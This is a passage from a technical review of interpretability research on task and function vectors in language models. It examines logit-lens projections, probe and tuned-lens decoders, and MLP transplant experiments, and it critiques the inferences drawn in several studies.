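All of GPT-J's top 20 tokens for the "-ing" task are "-ing" forms, as we would expect if the vector promoted output words. Pythia 12B's top tokens are mostly letters and function words, yet its accuracy is almost the same. None of the three models produced an "-ing" form from a bare query, so the vector must have supplied the task in each case. For French to English, LLaMA 13B is the only model whose top tokens describe the task, and it has the lowest accuracy.

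These vectors are whole hidden states, so the projection is simply the logit lens applied at the arrow. It can pick up traces of the dummy query and anything else that the state contains. Todd and colleagues projected function vectors, which include only the outputs of selected attention heads, and got word lists that mostly match the type of output:

- **Country to capital:** "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London", "Madrid"
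- **Singular to plural:** "cards", "stocks", "helmets", "items", "phones"
- **Present to past:** "received", "changed", "killed", "answered", "Changed"
- **Capitalising a word:** "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter", "Actor", "Container"
- **Antonyms:** "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate", "destroy"
- **English to French:** fragments such as "masc", "embr" and "è"

The first four lists are consistent with a constant shift that raises the scores of a whole category of words, while the query determines which word in the category comes out on top. Antonyms have no such category, since almost any adjective is the opposite of another, and the projection instead gives words that suggest reversal. Todd and colleagues describe the French tokens as nonsense. Some could be the beginnings of French words, since a tokeniser built mainly on English text tends to split French words into pieces, but the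 list contains no complete French word that would serve as a translation.

### Rebuilding a vector from its projection

A vector can project to capital cities without working by promoting them. To test whether the projected words account for the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors with nearly the same projection and injected those. They started from $Q_t = D(v_t)$, kept its top $k$ tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. Calling the result $Q_{tk}$, they used an optimiser to find

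$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. They did this for the top 100 tokens and for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. The matches were close, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence below 0.015 in every case, where zero means identical distributions. They then measured accuracy on prompts without examples:

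| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched | KL divergence, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% | 0.0137 |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% | 0.0053 |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% | 0.0019 |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% | 0.0056 |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.0139 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 0.0145 |

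When only the top 100 tokens were matched, accuracy on four of the six tasks fell to about 5%, close to GPT-J's average with no vector. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information that a model needs but that their top tokens do not express.

Some of the loss may have a simpler cause. The top-100 target puts all the probability on 100 tokens, so the new vector has to make every other token far less likely. In the capitalisation task, the right answer can be almost any capitalised word, so it will usually be outside those 100. But there are fewer than 200 capital cities, so 100 tokens can cover many of them. This would explain why the top-100 vector works best on the capital-cities task.

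Capitals are also the only task where matching all the tokens worked less well than matching 100. The results varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The top-100 vector may have done better because it promoted cities more exclusively, since the optimiser no longer had to reproduce the probabilities of thousands of irrelevant tokens. It is still odd that the all-token vector scored 54 points below the original when its projection was the closest match of the six.

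A perfect match to all the tokens would in fact have recovered almost the whole vector. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have identical projections, their logits can differ only by a constant $c$:

$$W_U\big(\mathrm{LN}(v_1)-\mathrm{LN}(v_2)\big) = c\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In a model such as GPT-J, this amounts to about 50,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which will normally force $\mathrm{LN}(v_1) = \mathrm{LN}(v_2)$. The two vectors can then differ only in length and by a constant added to every coordinate, both of which layer normalisation removes.

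The all-token vectors must therefore lack either the right length or small details of direction that hardly affect the KL divergence. The divergence is insensitive to errors on unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million, an error of a whole logit adds less than a millionth to the total. Thousands of such errors can noticeably change the vector's direction while keeping the divergence close to zero.

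The test therefore shows that the top words are not enough, but the missing information may still be in the projection. For English to French, the top 100 tokens gave 4.8%, while the full distribution gave 42.0%, almost as much as the original vector. Most of the information needed for this task was in the relative scores of tokens ranked far below the top words.

The depth of injection also limits what the test can show about output words. Researchers usually inject function vectors about a third of the way through the network, where the next layers may not use the same coordinates as the unembedding. A vector that points at the capitals in the unembedding's coordinates could fail when injected there, even if the original vector promotes capitals after many layers of processing.

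### Accurate vectors that project to fragments

Nadaf ran a larger survey of projections on the same 12 tasks and six models, which are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each vector, Nadaf counted how many of the top 50 tokens matched a correct output for any input in the task. Both "Rome" and "Paris" would count for a capitals vector, so the measure can detect a push towards the category as well as towards one answer.

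On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of the 50 tokens were correct outputs, depending on the model, or fewer than two tokens. The share was near zero even for past tenses, plurals and English-to-Spanish translation, where accuracy with the vector exceeded 90%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for past tenses projected to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", and the one for antonyms to "nts", "ible" and "ward". Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers.

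The measure is strict. The object-colour task has only about eight answers, so a projection with every colour at the top would score 16% if each colour appeared once. A past tense counts only if its verb is among the 90 in the dataset, so "received" or "killed" might not count. But "deo" and "aday" are not past tenses of any verb, so a looser measure would not make these projections look like the ones from Todd and colleagues.

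The exception was the task of naming a word's first letter. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, about 82% of the top tokens for this task's vector were single characters. Nadaf points out that they were not the correct specific letters, but one fixed vector cannot favour "d" for "dog" and "c" for "cat". The projection suggests that the vector raises the scores of letters in general, and that the query determines which letter is chosen. The vector is also one of the less effective ones in that model, raising accuracy from 17% to 36%.

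Nadaf presents the survey as extending Todd and colleagues' findings, but the results partly disagree. Todd and colleagues' function vectors for plurals, past tenses and capitals projected to words of the right kind. One possible reason for the difference is that Nadaf subtracts the mean state on prompts without examples, and those prompts also name the task. If wording such as "The capital of France is" already moves the state towards capital cities, the subtraction removes that shift. Todd and colleagues' prompts convey the task only through examples, so their vectors have to contain more of it. The difference may also come from the models used, since Hendel and colleagues' lists vary considerably between models.

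Another possibility is that Nadaf's vectors do point towards answer words, but in coordinates that the unembedding does not use until later. Nadaf tested this with a simplified tuned lens, which rescales each coordinate of the vector and adds an offset before the projection. The average share of correct outputs rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. The largest gain was in the base version of Mistral 7B, from 3.4% to 5.3%.

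The result rules out a mismatch of scale between the coordinates, but later layers may still rotate the vector towards the answers. The correction treats each coordinate separately, so it cannot rotate a vector. A 90-degree rotation turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, for example, which no rescaling of the coordinates can do. The test therefore cannot establish Nadaf's inference that the vectors do not encode answers in any linearly accessible form.

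### Learned vectors before and after rotation

The film-review vectors that Yang and colleagues trained in Llama 3.1 8B fit this possibility. The vectors for late layers projected to words related to the task. Vectors for early layers projected to apparently random tokens until the fitted rotation moved them towards task words.

Only the layer changes in this comparison, while the task, model and training method stay the same, so depth alone can make a projection incoherent. An early vector may still have the same effect on every query, since the later layers could rotate any vector of this kind towards the words "positive" and "negative" by the same amount. Projecting the vector before this rotation cannot distinguish that case from a computation that depends on the query.

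However, the rotated projections are weaker evidence than the unrotated ones, because the rotation is fitted to the vector's effect on the final hidden state. If injecting the vector makes the model answer "positive" or "negative", that effect has to favour those words. The fitted rotation will therefore tend to turn the vector towards them, whether or not the layers in between are linear.

Yang and colleagues also trained five vectors at layer 16 for each of their seven tasks and compared their directions. Vectors for the same task were similar to one another, and those for different tasks mostly were not, except that the SNLI and RTE vectors had a moderate cosine similarity. They attribute this to the two tasks' shared labels and infer that the labels' unembedding directions largely determine where a learned vector points. But both tasks also involve judging whether one sentence follows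 from another, so a vector that represented this relation could produce the same similarity. Comparing two tasks with the same labels but unrelated questions would separate the two explanations.

### Vectors that steer towards one word

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) seems to contradict Nadaf's result, because it finds that the unembedding predicts which vectors work. The vectors come from families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, the experiment takes the mean state on prompts with one answer, the target, and subtracts the mean state on the others:

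$$d_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{target}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{other}}.$$

It then adds $d_\ell$ to prompts with the other answer and measures how much the probability of the target rises.

The main predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first when applied to the ordinary hidden state rather than to this vector. In each of five models, the share's maximum over layers had a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 families. Part of the correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a share above 10%, the correlation was 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Only 9 to 14 families per model passed that threshold.

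The paper also projects the steering vector itself, which is the measurement to compare with Nadaf's. In three models, the target word's score in this projection correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. In Gemma 2 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, the target ranked first for families such as metal and wood, and third for Europe and Asia. For even and odd numbers, it ranked beyond 13,000th, and the vector had almost no effect.

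The paper explains these results by an approximation. Writing $C$ for the final normalisation and unembedding together,

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d).$$

If this holds, the vector shifts the logits by the same amounts on every prompt, and the projection shows which words it raises. The formula leaves out the layers after $\ell$, so it should work best near the end of the network. $C(d)$ gives only the direction of the shift, not its size.

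One likely reason for the disagreement is therefore that different kinds of vector work at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best place to inject Nadaf's vectors for capitals was on average between layers 6 and 7. In the same model, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that the logit lens almost never gives the right answer in the first 70–80% of the network, and that steering has a larger effect at layers where the lens is more accurate. A vector injected late in the network passes through few layers that could change it, so its projection onto the vocabulary is close to its effect on the logits.

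The two kinds of vector are also used for different purposes. In one test, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* subtracts the mean state on prompts whose answer is "London" from the mean state on prompts whose answer is "Paris". Injecting the resulting vector at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B makes the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", and "The capital of England is" with "Paris". Injecting it at layer 13 has no effect. Since the target is always "Paris", an experimenter can look up that word's rank in the projection.

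A vector for capitals has no single target, so even if it worked only by making capitals in general more likely, its effect would be spread over nearly 200 names. For antonyms, the possible targets include most adjectives, so the projection may not reveal any small set of words. The high correlations for single-answer vectors therefore do not imply that a working task vector should project to its answers. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of depth would require testing both kinds of vector at the same layer of the same model, with a comparable measure of success.

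## Whether the answer can be read in the layers after injection

A task vector can project to meaningless fragments and still lead the model to the right word, so the answer has to appear somewhere between the injection and the output. Researchers can look for it by applying the logit lens to the hidden state at each layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output, because no layers remain to change the state. If the model's next token is "Rome", the lens must rank "Rome" first there. Applying the lens to the preceding layers shows how much earlier "Rome" reaches that rank.

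### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf compared how often a vector works with how often the lens finds the answer, using the same 12 tasks and six models as the survey of projections. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, the steering score is the accuracy with the vector at the best layer, strength and prompt wording. The lens score is the share of queries for which the first token of the correct answer is among the ten highest-ranked tokens, also at the best layer. A score of at least 10% counts as a success. Nadaf expected to find tasks whose answers were readable although the vector failed, but the opposite was more common:

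| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vector works | 58 | 10 |
| Vector fails | 3 | 1 |

The three cases in the bottom left are marginal. Two are spelling a word backwards in the Mistral models. Both have lens scores of 13.8%, and their steering scores are 8% and 6%, so all four scores are close to the threshold. The third is reversing the sentiment of a text in the base version of Mistral. For this task, the lens score only measures whether the hidden state leans the correct way, towards positive or negative words. The score of 41.7% counts as a success, even though guessing would score about 50% if both directions were equally common.

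In some of the ten cases in the top right, the vector's accuracy is far higher than the lens score. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for capitals reached 88% accuracy with the best of eight prompt wordings (66.5% on average), while the lens score was no higher than 5.6% at any layer. In the instruction-tuned version, the vector for naming a word's first letter reached 96%, compared with a lens score of 4.7%.

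Nadaf also compared the best layer for injection with the first layer where the lens score reaches 10%. These were layers 8 and 24 for plurals in the base version of Llama, and about layers 5 and 30 for capitals in the instruction-tuned version. Excluding combinations where the lens never reached 10%, the median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26. Nadaf takes this delay as further evidence that the vector encodes instructions rather than an answer, since instructions need many layers to run.

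### Readings taken without the vector

The lens scores in both comparisons come from runs without an injected vector, so the ten cases do not show whether the answer becomes readable in the layers after injection. Without the vector, the base version of Llama gives the right capital only 8% of the time, and we would expect a low lens score on these runs. With the vector, it gives the right capital 88% of the time. The comparison therefore shows only that the vector makes the model produce the answer much more often.

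The gap between layers has the same weakness, since one layer is measured in runs with the vector and the other in runs without it. Even without an injection, the lens tends to reveal answers only in late layers, so any vector that works best early in the network will show a gap. A gap would also appear if later layers gradually rotated the vector towards the names of capitals, by the same amount for every country.

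### Two stronger decoders

Middle layers might hold the answer in coordinates that the unembedding does not use, so Nadaf also applied the simplified tuned lens to the hidden states. For each layer, Nadaf trained this correction to match the model's final state, using about 8,000 hidden states from runs without a vector. It closed only one of 14 gaps, raising the score for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. On average, it made answers slightly harder to read in five of the six models.

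This result adds little, because the correction is meant to reproduce the final state of a model that is not performing the task. For capitals in the base version of Llama, the lens score peaks at 5.6% in the last layer. Even a correction that reproduced the final state exactly would score 5.6% at every earlier layer. The actual correction also scored 5.6%.

The starting figure of 14 gaps does not match the 10 in the main table. The vector works in 68 combinations in both counts, so four of them must have changed from readable to unreadable. The sentiment task probably explains this change. All six models pass the 10% threshold on it when the score depends only on which way the state leans, and the vector works in five of them. If the second count instead required the first token of the answer, most of these five would become unreadable. The number of cases that are readable but not steerable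 also falls from three to two, as it would if the sentiment task in the base version of Mistral had become unreadable.

Nadaf's other decoder is a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained a probe for each task at every second layer, again on hidden states from runs without an injected vector, and tested it on inputs that were not in its training data.

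A probe with this much capacity can score well by learning which answers are common. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical probe on the same states with the answers reassigned at random, so that "France" might always go with "Lima". The control can learn the set of answers but no real relation between an input and its answer. A gap counts as closed if the real probe finds the answer among its top ten tokens at least 10% of the time and beats the control by at least 5 percentage points. By this rule, the probe closed five of the ten gaps:

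| Model | Task | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector | Lens | Probe | Control | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Capital | 8% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Llama | Category of a word | 4% | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | Yes |
| Llama Instruct | First letter | 27% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Gemma Instruct | First letter | 41% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | Yes |
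| Mistral Instruct | Capital | 2% | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Llama | First letter | 17% | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | No |
| Llama | Colour of an object | 3% | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | No |
| Gemma Instruct | Colour of an object | 6% | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | No |
| Mistral Instruct | Colour of an object | 2% | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | No |
| Mistral Instruct | Synonym | 9% | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | No |

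Nadaf describes the last five as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them are from the colour task, which has only about eight possible answers. A probe with ten guesses can list them all, and the control almost does. The real probe could hardly beat that control even if the hidden state contained the right colour, so we can't tell from these three results whether it does.

The failure on synonyms may also come from the probe. If the correct answer to a test input never occurs in the training data, the probe cannot learn to output it. This would explain why the probe scored 0% on past tenses and plurals in both Gemma models, where the ordinary lens scored between 67% and 90%. Since the probe misses answers that the ordinary lens finds, it is not a reliable test for answers that the lens misses.

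The five closed gaps are uncertain for related reasons. Most countries have their own capital, so the probe should rarely have seen a test country's answer in training, unless two capitals begin with the same token. Yet its best result for capitals in base Llama came from layer 2, which makes it doubtful that the probe was decoding the capital. The test sets were also small, with 80 to 150 prompts and every input repeated in eight wordings, so 11.8% in Mistral amounts to only one or two countries.

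The control may also be too easy to beat. Nadaf calls it a shuffle, which would preserve how often each answer occurs, but also describes drawing each new answer uniformly from the set of labels, which would make all answers about equally frequent. If the answers were drawn uniformly, a probe that always guessed the ten most common first letters would beat its control without using the hidden state. This is unlikely to explain all of the 91.2% in Gemma. But even the Gemma result does not show, as Nadaf concludes, that the information is encoded nonlinearly. The probe differs from the two lenses both in being nonlinear and in being trained on the answers, so a linear probe with the same training might have done as well.

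### Readings taken with the vector

A more direct test applies the lens to hidden states after the injection. Nadaf ran this test too and found that the results differed between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, with one of the prompt wordings, the vector raised the lens score for object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the base version of Llama, the highest score at any layer after injection was 7.8% for capitals and 3.5% for first letters, hardly more than without the vector.

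Nadaf proposes that in Mistral, the vectors write information about the answer into the residual stream in a form that the unembedding can read. In Llama and Gemma, they would instead change where attention heads attend or which MLP neurons are active, and leave nothing that the lens could detect at intermediate layers.

The division by family is less clear than these examples suggest, because Nadaf selected the Llama and Gemma cases for their low lens scores. Across all 12 tasks, vectors that gave higher accuracy also tended to change the lens score more, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 in the two Llama models, so vectors in Llama do leave visible traces on many tasks. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lens score rose by up to 100 percentage points for antonyms, past tenses and first letters, but by at most 7.8 points for capitals, which makes capitals look much the same in Mistral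 as in Llama. Nadaf acknowledges the variation within Mistral and describes the split between families as a tendency with exceptions.

Two other results that Nadaf cites in support do not separate the families well. One comes from activation patching, in which Nadaf copied the residual stream between runs that used vectors from different prompt wordings and measured how often the model then answered correctly. The averages were 28% and 30% in the Llama models, 21% and 10% in Gemma, and 22% and 18% in Mistral, so Mistral fell within the range of the other two. The other result is the correlation between a vector's length and its accuracy on other wordings, which was 0.13 in the instruction-tuned Mistral but about zero in the base version, and slightly negative in the Llama and Gemma models.

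### A contradiction at the last layer

The low lens scores after injection are hard to reconcile with the accuracy. In these experiments, the model always writes its most probable token, which is the token the lens ranks first at the last layer. If the first token after the prompt began the right capital for 88% of countries, the lens score at the last layer would be at least 88%. But the highest score reported for any layer after injection is 7.8%.

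A mechanism that the lens does not detect cannot explain this. A vector that redirects attention or activates different neurons still affects the output only through what the heads and MLPs add to the residual stream. The answer might not become readable until very late, but it has to be readable after the last layer.

The same contradiction occurs without any vector. The base version of Llama outputs the right first letter 17% of the time, but the lens never places that letter among the ten most likely tokens at any layer. For capitals, the low lens score is suspicious in itself, because the prompts make the task explicit. It would be surprising if Llama 3.1 8B did not have "Paris" among its ten most likely tokens after "The capital of France is". The base version of Gemma scores 93.3% on the same task.

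The two scores probably count different things. The lens score covers only the next token, whereas Nadaf lets the model generate up to five tokens, or three for first letters, before checking the answer. If a continuation such as "the city of Paris" counts as correct, the model can be right without "Paris" ranking near the top at the position where the lens is applied. The model may do part of the computation at a later token.

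Tokenisation could have a similar effect. The models' vocabularies contain separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. In the first-letter task, the lens is used to check for the letter without a space, but a model continuing an English sentence would usually write one. The lens would then miss a correct answer. If the tokenisers of the three families encode such answers differently, the lens readings could differ between families even if the models use the vector in the same way. The lens readings and the accuracy may also come from runs with different strengths of the vector.

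A mismatch between tokens would also explain why some of the probe's successes come so late in the network. For first letters, the probe did best at the last layer of the instruction-tuned Llama and at layer 38 of 42 in Gemma. The probe learns to output whichever version of a token its training labels use, so it can succeed even when the lens is scored against the wrong version. Nadaf instead concludes that the models store the letter in a direction that the unembedding does not pick up, but anything the unembedding does not pick up at the last layer has no effect on the next token.

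A better test would keep only the queries where the first token generated with the vector begins the correct answer, and track that exact token through the layers. The lens would then necessarily find the token at the last layer for every query, and the earlier layers would show when it emerges. Without this test, the near-zero readings in Llama and Gemma are not good evidence that the vector works through a channel hidden from the unembedding.

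### How labels emerge with learned vectors

Yang and colleagues took readings with the vector in place for film reviews, where the answer is a single word. They used the same Llama model as Nadaf, injected a learned vector at layer 8 or layer 24, and recorded three measures at each layer:

- **Lens accuracy:** how often the logit lens gives the correct label.
- **Logit difference:** how far the correct label is ahead of the incorrect one.
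- **Task alignment:** the average cosine similarity between the hidden state and the unembedding directions of the two labels.

Injecting either vector moved the measures from their values for a bare prompt towards their values for a prompt with examples. All three improved immediately after the late injection, but gradually after the early one, once the delay described above had passed. Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in seven other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

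Vectors can therefore have clearly readable effects in the intermediate layers of Llama models. The comparison with Nadaf's capitals is loose, since these vectors come from gradient descent and have only two labels to promote. Still, this result makes it less plausible that the effects of task vectors are generally unreadable in Llama.

The delay after layer 8 is consistent with the rotation that Yang and colleagues fitted. It does not confirm the rotation, because a nonlinear computation that combined the vector with the review over several layers could produce the same delay.

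The logit difference between the correct and incorrect labels better shows whether the readout depends on the query. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the logit of "positive" and 1 to that of "negative" on every review. The difference rises by 2 on favourable reviews and falls by 2 on hostile ones, so its average over equal numbers of both does not change. A constant shift like this can still raise task alignment, and it can raise lens accuracy by lifting both labels above unrelated words.

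If the average difference at the last layer is larger with the vector than without it, the vector must affect favourable and hostile reviews differently. A single matrix applied to the vector alone, as in the linear fit that Yang and colleagues use, could not produce this increase. The final normalisation is a possible exception, because it can enlarge all differences between logits if the vector shortens the state before rescaling.

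## What the MLP layers do

A task vector can produce "Warsaw" for Poland and "Beijing" for China only if the later layers combine it with the query or the model already ranks the right capital above the others. MLPs are obvious candidates for combining the vector with the query, because they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and a single neuron can respond to the task and the country together.

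### MLPs as key–value memories

The usual account of what an MLP stores comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which interprets the MLP as a memory with one entry per neuron. Each entry's key is $k_u$, the pattern that the neuron detects, and its value is $w_u$, the vector that the neuron writes.

To find out what the keys detect, graduate students examined 160 of them, sampled from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They read the 25 passages that activated each key most and found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers responded mostly to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in upper layers responded more often to a topic, such as television shows.

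The values were harder to link to particular words. Multiplying a value by the unembedding ranks the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the top word matched the word following the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is rare but far above chance (0.0004%). In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical passage also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron, so we should not expect one neuron to supply "Warsaw" by itself.

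Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's effect on the logit of a word $t$ into two factors. If $e_t$ is the word's row in the unembedding, and we leave the final normalisation aside, the neuron adds

$$g(k_u \cdot h)\,\big(e_t \cdot w_u\big).$$

The second factor depends only on the model's weights, so each neuron always promotes the same words. The first factor changes with the input and determines how strongly the neuron promotes them. In GPT-2, annotators linked 37% of the values' top tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. For example, one value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

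They also found that MLPs work mainly by promoting words. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at updates that put the model's eventual prediction in first place. Among the ten largest contributions to such an update, the highest score for that word averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a word lost first place, its average score was close to zero, so other words overtook it without the MLP lowering it much. If MLPs treat task vectors the same way, they are more likely to raise the scores of capitals than to lower the scores of countries. The last few layers are an exception, because some of their neurons strongly lower the leading word's score.

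### A lookup that needs both task and query

Let $h_x$ be the state at the arrow for query $x$, and suppose that the task vector $\theta$ reaches some later MLP unchanged. Leaving normalisation aside, the vector changes the activation of neuron $u$ by

$$\delta_u(x) = g\big(k_u\cdot h_x + k_u\cdot\theta\big) - g\big(k_u\cdot h_x\big).$$

In a lookup keyed on both task and query, $\delta_u(x)$ is large for some countries and near zero for others. In the earlier example, the vector raises the activation of the neuron with a threshold of 1.5 by 0.5 when the query is Italy and leaves it at zero otherwise, so the neuron can add "Rome" for Italy alone. Another neuron might respond strongly to $\theta$ whatever the country. Its $\delta_u$ would be about the same for every query, and it could only promote something that all the answers share, such as being a capital city.

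Copying an MLP's output from a prompt about Poland into one about China could distinguish between these possibilities. If the MLP looks up the capital, its output would contain "Warsaw" and push the model towards the wrong city. If the MLP promotes capitals in general, the rest of the hidden state, which contains information about China, would determine the city.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) carried out this experiment in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They first used the logit lens to find where the answer appears. Their prompts contained one example and then a question. The three main tasks were naming capital cities, capitalising the first letter of a colour's name and putting verbs into the past tense.

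GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered from 0. When the question was about the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. The top word was still "Poland" after layer 19's attention heads wrote to the residual stream, so the MLP in that layer made the switch. Merullo and colleagues compare the switch to applying a function, get_capital, to the argument "Poland". They call the stage before the switch "argument formation", the switch itself "function application", and the stage after it "saturation".

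The same order appeared in most of the models tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM with 176 billion parameters. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, reproduced it in GPT-2 small, where the country becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. They also found that the final layer generally lowers the score of the correct answer. The answer's probability can change during saturation even while it stays in first place.

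The switch looks abrupt partly because the lens shows only which word ranks first. The logit for "Warsaw" can rise a little relative to the logit for "Poland" in every layer, but the top word changes only at the layer where the "Warsaw" logit becomes larger. Merullo and colleagues found that the difference between the two logits changes gradually, and they suggest that several consecutive MLPs make similar updates.

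Without the example in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium still went through the argument stage, with "Poland" rising to the top in late layers, but it then began its answer with "The", as in "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". On this prompt, the model needed the example to switch from the country to a bare capital. A task vector for capitals has to cause the same switch.

### Moving an MLP's output to another country

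To test whether the update at layer 19 was specific to Poland, Merullo and colleagues saved the MLP's output as a vector, $o_{\text{city}}$. They then gave GPT-2 Medium nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". In layers 18 to 23, the last six, they replaced every MLP output with the saved vector. They did the same for the other two tasks, again with a vector taken from a single prompt:

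| Task | Typical rank of the answer before | Answer ranked first afterwards | No real effect | No real effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 10th | 21.3% | 37% | 20% (US states) |
| Capitalising a colour | 5th | 53.5% | 4% | 5% (other words) |
| Present to past | 7th | 7.8% | 19% | 22% (irregular verbs) |

Many answers rose in rank without reaching first place. For example, the capital's typical rank, measured by averaging reciprocal ranks, improved from 10th to 3rd. Irregular past tenses improved about as much as regular ones, even though no single spelling change produces all the irregular forms.

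The transplanted vector is the same for every country, so when it leads to "Beijing", the information that selects Beijing must come from the rest of the residual stream, and the vector cannot be working mainly by promoting "Warsaw". That information was there before the transplant, when "Beijing" would typically have ranked about tenth among some 50,000 tokens, even though the text had nothing to do with capitals. Adding the vector this late shifts the logits in roughly the same way for every country.

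The failures are harder to interpret. Most often the top word did not change, and sometimes the model produced an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium only weakly associates less-mentioned countries with their capitals. Another possibility is that the model's own MLPs would have added something specific to Armenia, which the vector from the Polish prompt could not replace. Testing the unmodified model on a prompt that includes an example could help distinguish these explanations. If it correctly answers "Yerevan", weak knowledge is not why the transplant failed.

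Some failures come from tokenisation. GPT-2 splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", so a vector that capitalises "purple" has to promote "Pur", a fragment that occurs in many other words. In a test with 100 words whose capitalised form is split this way and 100 whose capitalised form is not, the transplant worked less well on the first group.

The transplant was also a strong intervention, because replacing six MLP outputs adds the same vector six times and removes everything those MLPs would normally have done. Replacing only one output raised the answer's rank but not to the top, and the improvement was about the same whichever late layer Merullo and colleagues chose.

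In GPT-J, the method again worked well for capitalising words, but it had a weaker effect on past tenses and barely helped with capital cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that the intervention needs different layers in that model. Yet the function vector that Todd and colleagues built for capital cities works well in GPT-J, so a fixed push from late MLPs has not been shown to explain how the model uses that vector.

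### Splitting the MLP's output into fixed and varying parts

Lv and colleagues examined what an MLP adds without moving its output to another prompt. They approximated the output of each MLP in GPT-2 small as a weighted sum of what was already in the residual stream, plus a constant vector:

$$m_\ell \approx b_\ell + \sum_k c_{\ell k}\, a_{\ell k} + c_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}.$$

Here $a_{\ell k}$ is the output of head $k$, $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state before the layer's heads write to it, and the coefficients $c$ are single numbers. They fitted the formula to prompts about the capitals of 15 countries, with 15 wordings for each country. When they put the approximated outputs back into the model, its output distribution differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.21, so the formula captures much of what the MLPs do on these prompts.

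One of the two heads that copy the country to the last position is in layer 9. A coefficient of −1 would mean that the MLP cancels a head's output. The coefficient for this head was 0.08. Of the other eleven heads in the layer, ten had coefficients between −0.26 and 0.04, and one had −0.64. The MLP therefore slightly amplified the head that copies the country and weakened most of the others, usually by about a quarter or less, so the country stood out a little more.

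Lv and colleagues say that a model gets from a country to its capital through the term $b_\ell$ in a deep MLP, which moves the residual stream towards the answer. But $b_\ell$ is the same for all 15 countries, so in this formula it cannot look up a different capital for each one. It can promote capitals in general, as the transplanted vector does. Some of the country-specific computation happens before the MLP, since the same head in layer 9 turns some country names directly into their capitals. The formula would also miss a lookup in the MLP if the neurons involved contributed only a small part of its output.

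### Recalling an answer or copying it from the prompt

Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs to see which tasks needed them. They compared two versions of a task, which differed by one character. Each prompt listed objects with their colours and asked for the colour of one of them. In one version, the example answer was "Silver", so the model had to turn "brown" in the prompt into "Brown". In the other, the example answer was "silver", so the model could copy "brown" unchanged.

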